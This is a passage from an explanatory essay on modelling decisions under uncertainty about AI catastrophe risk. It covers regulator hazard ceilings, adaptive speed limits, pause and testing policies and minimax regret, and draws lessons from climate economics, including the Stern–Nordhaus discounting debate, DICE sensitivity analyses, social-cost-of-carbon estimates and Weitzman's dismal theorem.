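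Without any safety knowledge, operating the final model would carry a hazard of 2.82 a month. The ceiling is 0.0492, so knowledge has to cut the hazard by a factor of 57. This requires S to reach ln(57), or about 4.05. Even if all computing power went to safety research, S would grow by at most 0.236 a month at the productivity that Gan fits to the scenario. The lab would need at least 17.2 months, and it has 30:

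lowest workable productivity = 4.05 / (0.236 × 30) = 0.57 of the fitted value

If productivity is lower than this, no plan can keep both promises. At half the fitted value, the lab would need 34 months, and the regulator would have to allow a delay of at least 16 months instead of 12 or raise the ceiling to at least 0.08 a month. The time needed grows without limit as productivity approaches zero, so the regulator can make both promises only if it can put a lower bound on productivity.

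Staying above 0.57 does not guarantee success, because the calculation leaves no computing power for developing the stronger models. Gan looks for a plan that is guaranteed to work. In this plan, the lab spends a year on safety research alone and then follows its original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the path takes an eighth of the lab's computing power instead of half, and the lab spends the rest on safety.

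This plan meets both requirements if productivity is at least 0.69 of the fitted value, which is 21% above the necessary bound of 0.57. Most of the gap arises because the necessary bound omits the hazard that training a stronger model adds. Between 0.57 and 0.69, nobody knows whether another plan would meet both requirements.

At a productivity of 0.69, the plan leaves an 8% risk of catastrophe, compared with 75% for full-speed development at the fitted productivity. The plan costs 13% of the value of AI services over five years. Customers receive no services for the first 30 months, and the loss is this small only because services are worth far more later. If better evidence let the regulator rule out any productivity below the fitted value, the cheapest plan of this kind would cost 4.1% of the five-year value, also with a risk of about 8%.

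### What the guarantee rests on

These numbers are based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, not on data. The group supplied the 18 months, the 75% risk, the year of allowable delay and a 40% risk under strict regulation. Gan treats that regulation as a 12-month pause and calculates how productive safety research must be for the pause to lower the risk from 75% to 40%. The result is the fitted value, at which a month of ordinary safety research removes 8.3% of all later hazard. The necessary bound of 0.57 corresponds to 4.8% a month, and nobody knows whether real research is that productive.

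The bounds also change with the equations. In the table, each bound is relative to the fitted productivity in its own version.

| Version of the scenario | Necessary bound | Bound for the learn-first plan |
|---|---|---|
| Main scenario | 0.57 | 0.69 |
| Full-speed development takes 36 months | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| Safety research becomes three times as productive | 0.22 | 0.64 |
| Half of early safety knowledge becomes useless | 0.49 | 1.07 |

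In the last row, the learn-first plan fails even at the fitted productivity, because lessons from early models no longer protect later ones well enough.

Both bounds stay the same if the full-speed risk is 25%, 10% or 5% instead of 75%. But Gan lowers the ceiling along with the risk, to 0.0018 a month in the 5% case.

A ceiling on monthly hazard also limits total risk less than it seems to. A lab that stayed at the ceiling for 30 months would have a cumulative hazard of 1.48, which is a 77% chance of catastrophe. The learn-first plan is much safer only because its hazard stays far below the ceiling most of the time.

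### Testing rules on many scenarios

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed robust decision making for long-term planning. The analyst tests each candidate policy in many scenarios and looks for the conditions that make it fail. The analyst then changes the policy so that it fails less often or less badly, and tests it again. Decision-makers consider probabilities only at the end, when they ask how likely the remaining failures would have to be for them to prefer another policy.

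Gan's paper contains a similar small test of six rules across ten versions of the safety technology. The versions differ, for example, in how productive research is and how well knowledge carries over to stronger models. Full-speed development has a 75% risk in every version. All the rules except the safety floor delay development by up to a year. The regrets below follow from the published results but are not in the paper.

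| Rule | Smallest fall in risk | Largest fall in risk | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum shares of computing power for customers and safety | 15 points | 71 points | 5.5 points |
| Pause, with the freed computing power used for safety | 21 points | 68 points | 9.9 points |
| Safety floor: more safety research at customers' expense | 7 points | 44 points | 31 points |
| Only older AI models may help with research | 12-point rise | 36 points | 52 points |
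| Pause, with all computing power used for customers | 6 points | 17 points | 57 points |
| Ceiling on monthly hazard | 24-point rise | 74 points | 83 points |

The worst-case rule favours a pause devoted to safety, while minimax regret favours minimum shares. The ceiling is the best rule in two of the ten versions, but it raises the risk in four. When safety research is weak, the lab has to develop its models very slowly to stay under the ceiling, and a moderate hazard lasting years can add up to more danger than a high one lasting months. The simulated lab slows down only when it reaches the ceiling, and it would do better if it built up safety knowledge in advance, as in the learn-first plan.

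After this ranking, a robust-decision analyst would consider redesigning the ceiling to address its failures, for example by adding a minimum share for safety research from the start. The analyst would also look for missing scenarios, because the ten chosen by one author cover only some of the ways a rule could fail.

### Speed limits that respond to evidence

Koh and Sanguanmoo look for a worst-case guarantee when the regulator doesn't know what an AI company has learned or what it wants. In their model, the technology is either beneficial or harmful, and the company decides over time how far to scale it up but cannot scale it back down. The company may learn about the danger by using the technology, by waiting, or both, and it knows at least as much as the regulator. It is more eager to scale up than society would like, because it bears too little of the harm or captures too much of the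 gain.

The regulator can impose taxes, subsidies or limits that depend on everything the company has done so far. One option is an adaptive speed limit, which caps the technology at the scale the regulator would choose if it controlled the technology itself. The regulator adjusts the cap as its own evidence arrives. No other rule gives society a higher expected payoff in the worst case, however the company learns and however eager it is.

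The proof first sets an upper limit on what any rule can guarantee. The company may know only what the regulator knows, in which case no rule can do better than direct control by the regulator. The proof then shows that the speed limit always does at least as well as direct control. An overeager company stays below the cap only if it has bad news or expects to learn something worth waiting for, and any reason strong enough to hold back such a company also justifies holding back from society's point of view.

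For example, suppose full deployment gives society a gain of 1 if the technology is beneficial and a loss of 3 if it is harmful, while the company's loss would be only 1. Society should deploy if the chance of a benefit is above 75%, but the company wants to deploy if it is above 50%. A regulator who puts the chance at 80% allows full deployment, which gives society an expected gain of 0.2. Now suppose the company first runs a private test that has a four-in-five chance of raising its estimate of that chance to 95% and otherwise lowers it to 20%. The company deploys only after the good result, and society's expected gain rises to 0.64.

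The speed limit also works even if the regulator can't commit to future decisions. If the technology can take only a finite number of scales, the speed limit is the only rule with this guarantee that the regulator could never replace with one that does at least as well in every case and better in some.

The guarantee does not cover the regulator's own beliefs about the danger. If the regulator in the example put the chance of a benefit at 70%, the cap would be zero. Under Koh and Sanguanmoo's approach, the regulator therefore does not need a distribution over companies' knowledge and motives, but still needs a probability that the technology is harmful.

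### Choosing once or revising the choice

A policy that can change needs a less precise starting estimate. Bostrom's basic delay model can be used to estimate the benefit of this flexibility, although his paper doesn't include the following calculation. Suppose the initial risk is 50%, and safety work lowers it by either 1% or 10% a year, with equal probability. The best policy is to launch immediately if progress is slow and wait 9.4 years if it is fast.

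| Plan | Average life expectancy |
|---|---|
| Launch immediately | 700 years |
| Best fixed delay, 6.7 years | 767 years |
| Wait one year, learn the rate, then choose the date | 800 years |
| Know the rate from the start | 805 years |

The fixed delay is too long if progress is slow and too short if it is fast. Waiting a year and then choosing gives nearly the same result as knowing the rate of progress from the start. The calculation assumes that one year of research reveals the rate, which is optimistic.

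In Bostrom's model with safety tests, the planner instead learns which of the seven initial risk levels is true, and safety work follows a known schedule. Each time safety work lowers the risk by a further 20%, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Without test results, the average risk after two rounds would be 32%. By Bayes' rule, two passes lower that estimate to 13% and two failures raise it to 56%.

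The result is a policy instead of a launch date. The planner launches early if the system keeps passing and waits if it keeps failing. In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the delay is short, typically less than two years unless the system started out very dangerous. Testing always raises expected welfare, sometimes through an earlier launch and sometimes through a safer one. The gains are small in percentage terms, partly because the tests are infrequent and cannot reliably distinguish a 10% risk from a 20% one.

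A plan to revise a policy can also fail for political reasons. Bostrom warns that testing has little value if leaders won't act on the results. A temporary pause could become permanent if each new group of decision-makers had its own reasons to wait. A pause that comes too early and appears pointless could make people less willing to pause later. Hardware and algorithms might also keep improving during a pause, so that AI advances dangerously fast once it ends.

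Growing computing power can also limit how long a pause remains possible. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a pause agreed by two rival countries. At the start, the country that is behind would need 12 months to catch up by cheating, which gives the leader time to respond. After two years, it would need less than six months, because it would have far more computing power. In the example, the countries can sustain the agreement for 18.9 months, or for 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. A government that plans to gather evidence during a pause before deciding whether to extend it may therefore be unable to extend it.

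### Objections to worst-case reasoning

A common objection is that extreme possibilities determine the decision. In the race-or-pause example, a single forecast of 99.9% raises the maximum regret of racing to 34 years, whether one expert in two or one in a million believes it. The modeller can exclude such forecasts only by judging them too unlikely to matter, which is a judgement about probability.

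Extreme possibilities can also favour either policy. One can imagine a race that ends in extinction, or a pause that delays the AI needed to stop an engineered pandemic. Worst-case reasoning gives a clear answer only after somebody has decided which of these scenarios to include.

Minimax regret can change its recommendation when a policy that it does not choose is added, a weakness it shares with scaling moral views to equal ranges. If p ranges from 0 to 10%, it recommends racing, which has a maximum regret of 1.6 years, compared with 2.0 for the pause. Suppose the government also considers a longer pause that removes 60% of the risk and costs 5 years of consumption. With this option included, the maximum regret is 5.8 years for racing, 4.2 for the original pause and 5.0 for the longer one. Minimax regret now recommends the original pause over racing, although neither policy has changed.

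Defenders can reply that a bound requires less knowledge than a full distribution. Gan's regulator doesn't need to know how likely each level of productivity is, only whether it could be below 0.69, which research could investigate directly. A bound can also be reported as a switching value. With a lower limit of zero for p, minimax regret favours a pause once the upper limit is above 11%, and readers can judge whether a risk that high is possible.

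A modeller can also combine the two approaches by giving most of the weight to a preferred distribution and the rest to the worst case. In the simulation with independent inputs, a pause gains 0.19 years on average, while under the worst combination of p, r and k within their ranges it loses 4.5 years. The recommendation changes from a pause to a race once the worst case receives about 4% of the weight, so anyone who recommends a pause based on that average needs to be at least 96% confident in the distributions behind it.

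## What climate economics learned from the same exercise

Climate economists have argued about uncertain inputs since the 1990s. Their main tool is the integrated assessment model, which joins a model of the economy to a model of the climate. Production causes emissions, emissions warm the planet, and warming reduces later production. The best known is William Nordhaus's DICE, which Crost and Traeger adapted in their work on averaged policies. Economists use these models to find the best path for emissions cuts, or to estimate the social cost of carbon, the damage from one extra tonne of emissions.

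Von Below (2008) ran a typical uncertainty analysis, drawing full sets of inputs at random for a modified version of RICE, a model that divides DICE's world into regions. If governments do nothing, the median warming between 1900 and 2105 is about 4.5°C, with a 99% range of 3.0 to 6.9°C. Uncertainty about economic inputs, as well as about the climate, contributes noticeably to that range.

### The Stern Review and its discount rate

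In 2006 a team led by the economist Nicholas Stern published a review of climate economics for the British government. The team estimated the total cost of unchecked climate change at 5% to 20% of consumption per person, lost permanently from then on. *Some Economics of 'Dangerous' Climate Change* defends this estimate.

The estimate came from PAGE2002, a model that covers eight regions and 200 years and has distributions for 31 key inputs. Stern's team ran it as a Monte Carlo simulation with two climate scenarios. The table gives the mean loss of consumption, with the 5th and 95th percentiles in brackets.

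| Damage counted | Standard climate | More sensitive climate |
|---|---|---|
| Market losses only | 2.1% (0.3–5.9%) | 2.5% (0.3–7.5%) |
| Market losses and risk of catastrophe | 5.0% (0.6–12.3%) | 6.9% (0.9–16.5%) |
| The same, plus health and the environment | 10.9% (2.2–27.4%) | 14.4% (2.7–32.6%) |

The upper figure of 20% also gives extra weight to losses in poor countries. Under the standard climate, the mean rises fivefold from the first row to the last because the team counted more kinds of damage. The percentiles in the first row do not reflect these additional kinds of damage.

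The debate that followed was mostly about inputs that the simulation held fixed. Stern's team set the pure rate of time preference, ρ, at 0.1% a year and relative risk aversion, γ, at 1. With consumption growth of 1.3%, the Ramsey formula gives a discount rate of 1.4%. Nordhaus used a ρ of 1.5% and a discount rate of around 5%. The present value of $1,000 of damage in 100 years is about $250 at Stern's rate and $7 at Nordhaus's.

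*Sensitivity analysis* (John Q, 2006), a blog post written two months after the Review appeared, identified ρ as the crucial input. Nordhaus (2007) tested this in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*. Putting Stern's ρ and γ into DICE raised the best carbon price for 2015 from about $35 to about $360 per tonne of carbon. When Nordhaus kept Stern's ρ but raised γ until the model matched observed market returns, the price fell back nearly to its original level. The choice of ρ therefore matters greatly when γ is 1, but much less when γ is high enough to match market returns.

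Stern chose a rate of 0.1% to represent the yearly chance that humanity dies out for reasons unrelated to climate change. That amounts to 9.5% over a century, which is three times the central value of p in the race-or-pause example. An AI modeller who copies Stern's rate and then adds a separate probability of extinction from AI may count part of the same risk twice.

### What the sensitivity tests could support

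Stern's team published sensitivity tests only after Nordhaus had criticised the discount rate, according to *When All Models Are Wrong* in Issues in Science and Technology. In *Sensitivity analysis didn't help*, Saltelli and d'Hombres (2010) argued that these tests did not support the Review's claims. Anderson, Borgonovo and colleagues (2014) summarise the critique in *Uncertainty in Climate Change Modeling*. They write that everyone in the debate had changed inputs one at a time, so the tests did not help anyone defend a conclusion.

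The objection applies most strongly to the claim that the results were robust, because varying ρ with γ fixed, and then γ with ρ fixed, does not test the combination that Nordhaus used to bring the carbon price back down. It applies less strongly to the PAGE simulation itself, which varied 31 inputs together.

Issues in Science and Technology also criticises the Review for false precision. The Review forecast that climate change could cause an additional 165,000 to 250,000 child deaths a year in South Asia and sub-Saharan Africa by 2100. The top of that range is only about 50% above the bottom, although the forecast depends on economic growth, medicine and regional weather over a century.

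### Varying every input in DICE

Nordhaus published his own uncertainty analysis of DICE in 2008. He used earlier studies to select eight inputs, gave each a distribution, and varied them one at a time by one to six standard deviations.

The ranking of these eight inputs depends on how far they move. The coefficient that converts warming into damage always has the largest effect on the social cost of carbon. Climate sensitivity, the warming caused by a doubling of carbon dioxide, ranks second when each input moves by one or three standard deviations, but productivity growth ranks second at two. The effect of productivity growth on emissions a century ahead also changes direction. Emissions rise from 19 billion tonnes of carbon a year to 104 billion as productivity growth moves up by four standard deviations, then fall to 25 billion at six, probably because the faster-growing economy has already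 burned most of its fossil fuel.

Anderson and colleagues then varied all 51 inputs in DICE at once, in 10,000 runs, and ranked them by Borgonovo's delta for each of five results: the social cost of carbon, the best carbon tax, emissions, temperature and total utility. None of Nordhaus's eight inputs ranked first for any of these results. The damage exponent, which determines how steeply damage rises with temperature, ranked first for both the carbon tax and emissions. Nordhaus had varied the damage coefficient but not the exponent.

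This finding is less damaging to Nordhaus than it looks, because Anderson and colleagues varied every input by 10% either side of its standard value. Inputs that economists can measure well therefore had the same relative range as inputs that are mostly guesswork. The input that ranked first for the social cost of carbon measures how strongly output responds to capital, which economists have plenty of data on. If the standard value of the damage exponent is 2, it varied only from 1.8 to 2.2, which is much narrower than the real uncertainty about it. Ranges of 5% and 20% gave similar results, but they also treated every input alike. The exercise shows which inputs DICE is sensitive to, but it is only a partial guide to which ones deserve more research.

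The input γ had by far the most influence on total utility, but that ranking has the problem with units described earlier. It is fairer to rank the inputs by their influence on the best carbon tax, and γ came fourth in that ranking.

### Interactions and the choice of policy

*Identifying parametric controls and dependencies in integrated assessment models* (Butler, Reed and colleagues, 2014) applied Sobol indices to three climate policies in DICE. *Sobol's Method and the DICE Model* (Reed, 2012) presented earlier results from this project, with 31 inputs and more than 8 million samples. The table gives each input's share of the variance in total climate costs if the world delays emissions cuts.

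| Input | First-order share | Total share |
|---|---|---|
| Damage exponent | 11% | 59% |
| Climate sensitivity | 8% | 46% |
| Savings rate | 6% | 38% |
| Initial productivity growth | 4% | 31% |
| Upper limit on population | 3% | 22% |
| Initial change in carbon intensity | 1% | 14% |

The damage exponent's total share of the variance is 48 percentage points higher than its first-order share, so interactions account for at least 48% of the variance. A high exponent does little harm in a small economy with a mild climate response, but it does great harm in a rich, hot world. Butler and colleagues conclude that testing inputs one at a time, from a short list that experts picked in advance, can misclassify the important inputs and direct research money to the wrong questions.

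The ranking also depends on the policy. If the world holds warming to 2°C, the savings rate has a total share of 48% and climate sensitivity only 18%, and the price of clean replacement technology also becomes important, with 14%. The same is true in the race-or-pause example, where the value of racing, (1 − p) × W, does not depend on r or k. A modeller who studied only racing would conclude that neither parameter matters.

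Standard input values gave low estimates of the costs. With those values, the total cost a century from now of a policy meant to keep carbon dioxide below twice its pre-industrial level was 3.6% of consumption. The median across Reed's samples was 6.8%, and only 14% of the samples were below 3.6%. *Inaction and climate stabilization uncertainties lead to severe economic risks* reports a similar gap for the same kind of policy. Its reference cost was $1.2 trillion, but more than 90% of the samples exceeded that, and the worst exceeded $60 trillion.

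Butler and colleagues chose ranges for the inputs without claiming that any combination was more likely than another, so these percentages are not probabilities. They also held each policy fixed in every sample, so the $60 trillion figure applies only if governments keep to the same emissions path while the damage mounts. Real governments would probably change course, and Lemoine and Rudik find that such policies lack this flexibility.

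### Uncertain inputs or different models

In *Modeling Uncertainty in Integrated Assessment of Climate Change*, Gillingham, Nordhaus and colleagues (2018) gave six models the same uncertain inputs: population growth, productivity growth and climate sensitivity. This let them compare uncertainty about inputs with differences between models.

Some of the models are too slow for thousands of runs, so the team worked in two stages:

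1. Run each model on a grid with five values of each input, or 125 combinations, and fit a smooth function that imitates its results.
2. Choose a probability distribution for each input, and run a Monte Carlo simulation on the fitted functions instead of the models.

The uncertain inputs caused more of the variation in the results than the differences between the models did, so it is more reasonable to simulate a single climate model and treat the spread of its results as a rough guide to the overall uncertainty.

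But the six models aren't a random sample of possible models. Their builders read the same literature, and some of the models don't estimate damage from warming at all. Six similar models would show little structural uncertainty even if all of them were wrong. *Synthesis of evidence yields high social cost of carbon due to structural model variation and uncertainties* (Moore, Drupp and colleagues, 2024) covers a wider range of structures. It collects 1,823 estimates from 147 studies, with an average of $132 per tonne of carbon dioxide. Reweighting the estimates according to which model features experts considered realistic raised the average to $283, with half of the distribution between $97 and $369. Features such as climate tipping points and damage to economic growth made a large difference.

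### The social cost of carbon

*Comprehensive evidence implies a higher social cost of CO2* (Rennert, Errickson and colleagues, 2022) reports a simulation of this kind that draws population, economic growth, emissions, the climate response, sea level and damage from distributions based on statistics and expert surveys. With 10,000 draws and a discount rate of 2%, the mean cost is $185 per tonne of carbon dioxide, and the 5th and 95th percentiles are $44 and $413. The American government's estimate at the time was $51. Nordhaus's $35 per tonne of carbon is equivalent to about $10 per tonne of carbon dioxide.

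| Discount rate | Mean social cost per tonne |
|---|---|
| 3% | $80 |
| 2.5% | $118 |
| 2% | $185 |
| 1.5% | $308 |

Rennert and colleagues draw uncertain factual inputs at random and report results separately for each discount rate, following the compromise for value judgements described earlier, so readers can compare the effects of the two kinds of doubt. Halving the discount rate from 3% to 1.5% almost quadruples the mean social cost of carbon, while at a fixed rate of 2% the 95th percentile is more than nine times the 5th. Uncertainty about the facts therefore produces a wider spread than the choice of discount rate, although public debate has concentrated on the discount rate.

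About $90 of the $185 comes from temperature-related deaths and another $84 from agriculture. An American death is valued at around $10 million, and deaths in poorer countries at less, in proportion to income. Halving these values would lower the total to about $140, so the estimate depends heavily on the value assigned to a life, as do the results of Jones's models of AI.

More recent estimates have not converged. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (Bilal and Känzig, 2024) used global rather than local temperatures to estimate damage and arrived at more than $1,000 per tonne. Another influential paper, *The Economic Commitment of Climate Change* (Kotz, Levermann and Wenz, 2024), predicted that high emissions would reduce world output by 62% by 2100. Bearpark, Hogan and Hsiang (2025) found that removing faulty data for Uzbekistan lowered the predicted loss to 23%, and *Nature* retracted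 the original paper in December 2025. The paper's published margins of error did not account for the possibility that the data were wrong.

The economist Robert Pindyck rejects the whole approach in *Climate Change Policy: What Do the Models Tell Us?* (2013). He argues that modellers choose the damage function almost arbitrarily, so the models give a false impression of knowledge. He would rather ask experts directly about the chance of a catastrophic loss. His survey in *The Social Cost of Carbon Revisited* (2019) gave an average social cost of carbon of $200 per tonne or more, but only $80 to $100 after he removed outliers and kept the most confident experts. Replacing the model with a survey therefore still leaves the question of how to combine experts' conflicting estimates.

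### The dismal theorem

In all these simulations the expected loss is finite. Weitzman (2009) argues in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* that it may not be. His result, which he calls the dismal theorem, has five steps:

1. Suppose society can give up some consumption now to guarantee one extra unit in the future. If future consumption is c times today's, the standard utility formula makes that unit worth c^(−γ) units today, before discounting. When γ is 2, it is worth 100 if consumption has fallen to a tenth and a million if it has fallen to a thousandth.
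2. Because c is uncertain, society should be willing to give up the expected value, E[c^(−γ)].
3. If the logarithm of c has a normal distribution with a known spread, terrible outcomes become improbable faster than the extra unit becomes valuable. The expected value is finite.
4. Nobody knows the spread. Someone who has to estimate it from limited data should replace the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which has fat tails. The chance of an extreme result then falls only as a power of its size.
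5. The worth of the extra unit rises exponentially as log consumption falls, and exponential growth eventually overtakes any power. The expected value has no upper limit.

Suppose, for example, that the logarithm of c is centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1. Under a normal distribution, the chance that consumption falls to a thousandth of today's level or less is about 2.5 in a trillion. Under a Student-t distribution based on 11 observations, it is about 21 in a million. An extra unit of consumption at that level would be worth a million times what it is worth today, and multiplying each chance by a million gives 0.0000025 for the normal distribution and 21 for the Student-t. At a ten-thousandth of today's consumption, the Student-t figure rises to 168, and it keeps growing as consumption falls further. More observations make the tail thinner, but the total remains infinite for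 any finite number of them.

The expected value becomes finite if consumption has a floor. The table shows how much consumption society would give up today for one guaranteed unit of consumption in the future, with γ = 2 and no discounting.

| Lowest possible consumption | Normal, spread of 1 | Normal, spread of 1.5 | Student-t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/100 of today's | 7.4 | 58 | 22 |
| 1/1,000 | 7.4 | 87 | 69 |
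| 1/10,000 | 7.4 | 90 | 380 |
| No floor | 7.4 | 90 | unlimited |

Weitzman accepts that some limit must exist and caps the loss using a parameter like the value of a statistical life. He argues that the answer then depends on the cap. In the last column, lowering the floor from a hundredth to a ten-thousandth of today's consumption raises the answer 17-fold, and nobody could tell from climate data which floor is right.

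Nordhaus (2011) replies in *The Economics of Tail Events with an Application to Climate Change* that the theorem holds only under special conditions, when the tail is fat enough and people's dislike of very low consumption has no limit. The second condition implies that society would pay almost anything to avoid a tiny chance of total ruin, and people do not behave that way. Chevalier's figures on asteroid defence support him, at least as a description of how governments behave.

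*Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy* (Pindyck 2011) shows that once the loss has a limit, the shape of the tail no longer determines by itself how large a sacrifice is justified. In the table, the wider normal distribution has thin tails, yet it justifies a larger sacrifice than the Student-t distribution at the first two floors. Pindyck adds that if fat tails justified unlimited spending on climate change, they would also justify it for other possible catastrophes, such as pandemics and nuclear war, and society cannot spend everything on each of them.

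The replies weaken the theorem as a reason for unlimited spending, but not Weitzman's warning to modellers. A simulation with fat tails and no floor would still give a finite average after any number of draws, but that average would depend on the worst draw so far, and the usual standard error would not reveal this.

### What carries over to AI

Climate modellers can use physics, temperature records and evidence from ancient climates to narrow the plausible range of climate sensitivity. The top of von Below's 99% range for warming is only 2.3 times the bottom. In the 2023 adversarial collaboration on AI, the concerned group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe was about 170 times the sceptics' median. The same software can process both inputs, but a distribution for p mostly records opinion. A narrow range of results from an AI model therefore deserves less trust than the same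 range from a climate model.

AI research also has no equivalent of the six-model comparison, partly because the published models calculate different quantities. Modellers could still run a shared test by agreeing on distributions for the initial risk, the effect of safety work, mortality and discounting, then calculating the net gain from the same one-year pause in every model. Jones's and Bostrom's cutoffs nearly agree when both models use the same inputs, but they might diverge once a pause also changes the risk. Revisions to the AI Futures Project's forecasts came more from new equations than from new parameter values, which suggests that the reassuring result for climate models may not hold for AI.

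The experience with DICE is a reason to vary every input before choosing which ones to study. Even Nordhaus, who built the model, left the damage exponent off his list of eight inputs. AI modellers could make the same mistake, because most of them fix the shape of the relationship between safety work and risk in advance.

Extinction changes Weitzman's problem because death limits what each living person can lose. In the race-or-pause example, a person's expected loss from catastrophe is p × W. However fat-tailed the uncertainty about p, this loss cannot exceed W, which is 180 years of consumption at the central value.

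The limit applies only if the catastrophe kills people. With γ at 2, Jones's utility formula assigns 6 to the average American today and zero to death, but it also assigns zero to living on a seventh of the average American's consumption, or $8,000 a year. At $4,000, utility is −7. A permanent fall to that level would lose 13 units of utility, more than twice the 6 lost in extinction, although many people live on less than $4,000 today and few would call their lives worse than death. A modeller who includes disasters that people survive, such as economic collapse after a loss of control, needs to set a floor on utility to keep Weitzman's problem from returning.

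It can also return when the model counts future generations. Suppose the number of people who would live if humanity survived is at least 1 billion, and that each tenfold increase is a tenth as likely. If the modeller allows no more than 1 billion future people, the expected number is 1 billion. With a maximum of 10 billion it is 3.3 billion, and each further tenfold increase in the maximum adds another 2.3 billion, without limit. In the earlier table with γ at 1, counting about 2.3 billion future people was enough to change the recommendation, so the modeller's choice of maximum would determine whether the model recommends race or pause.
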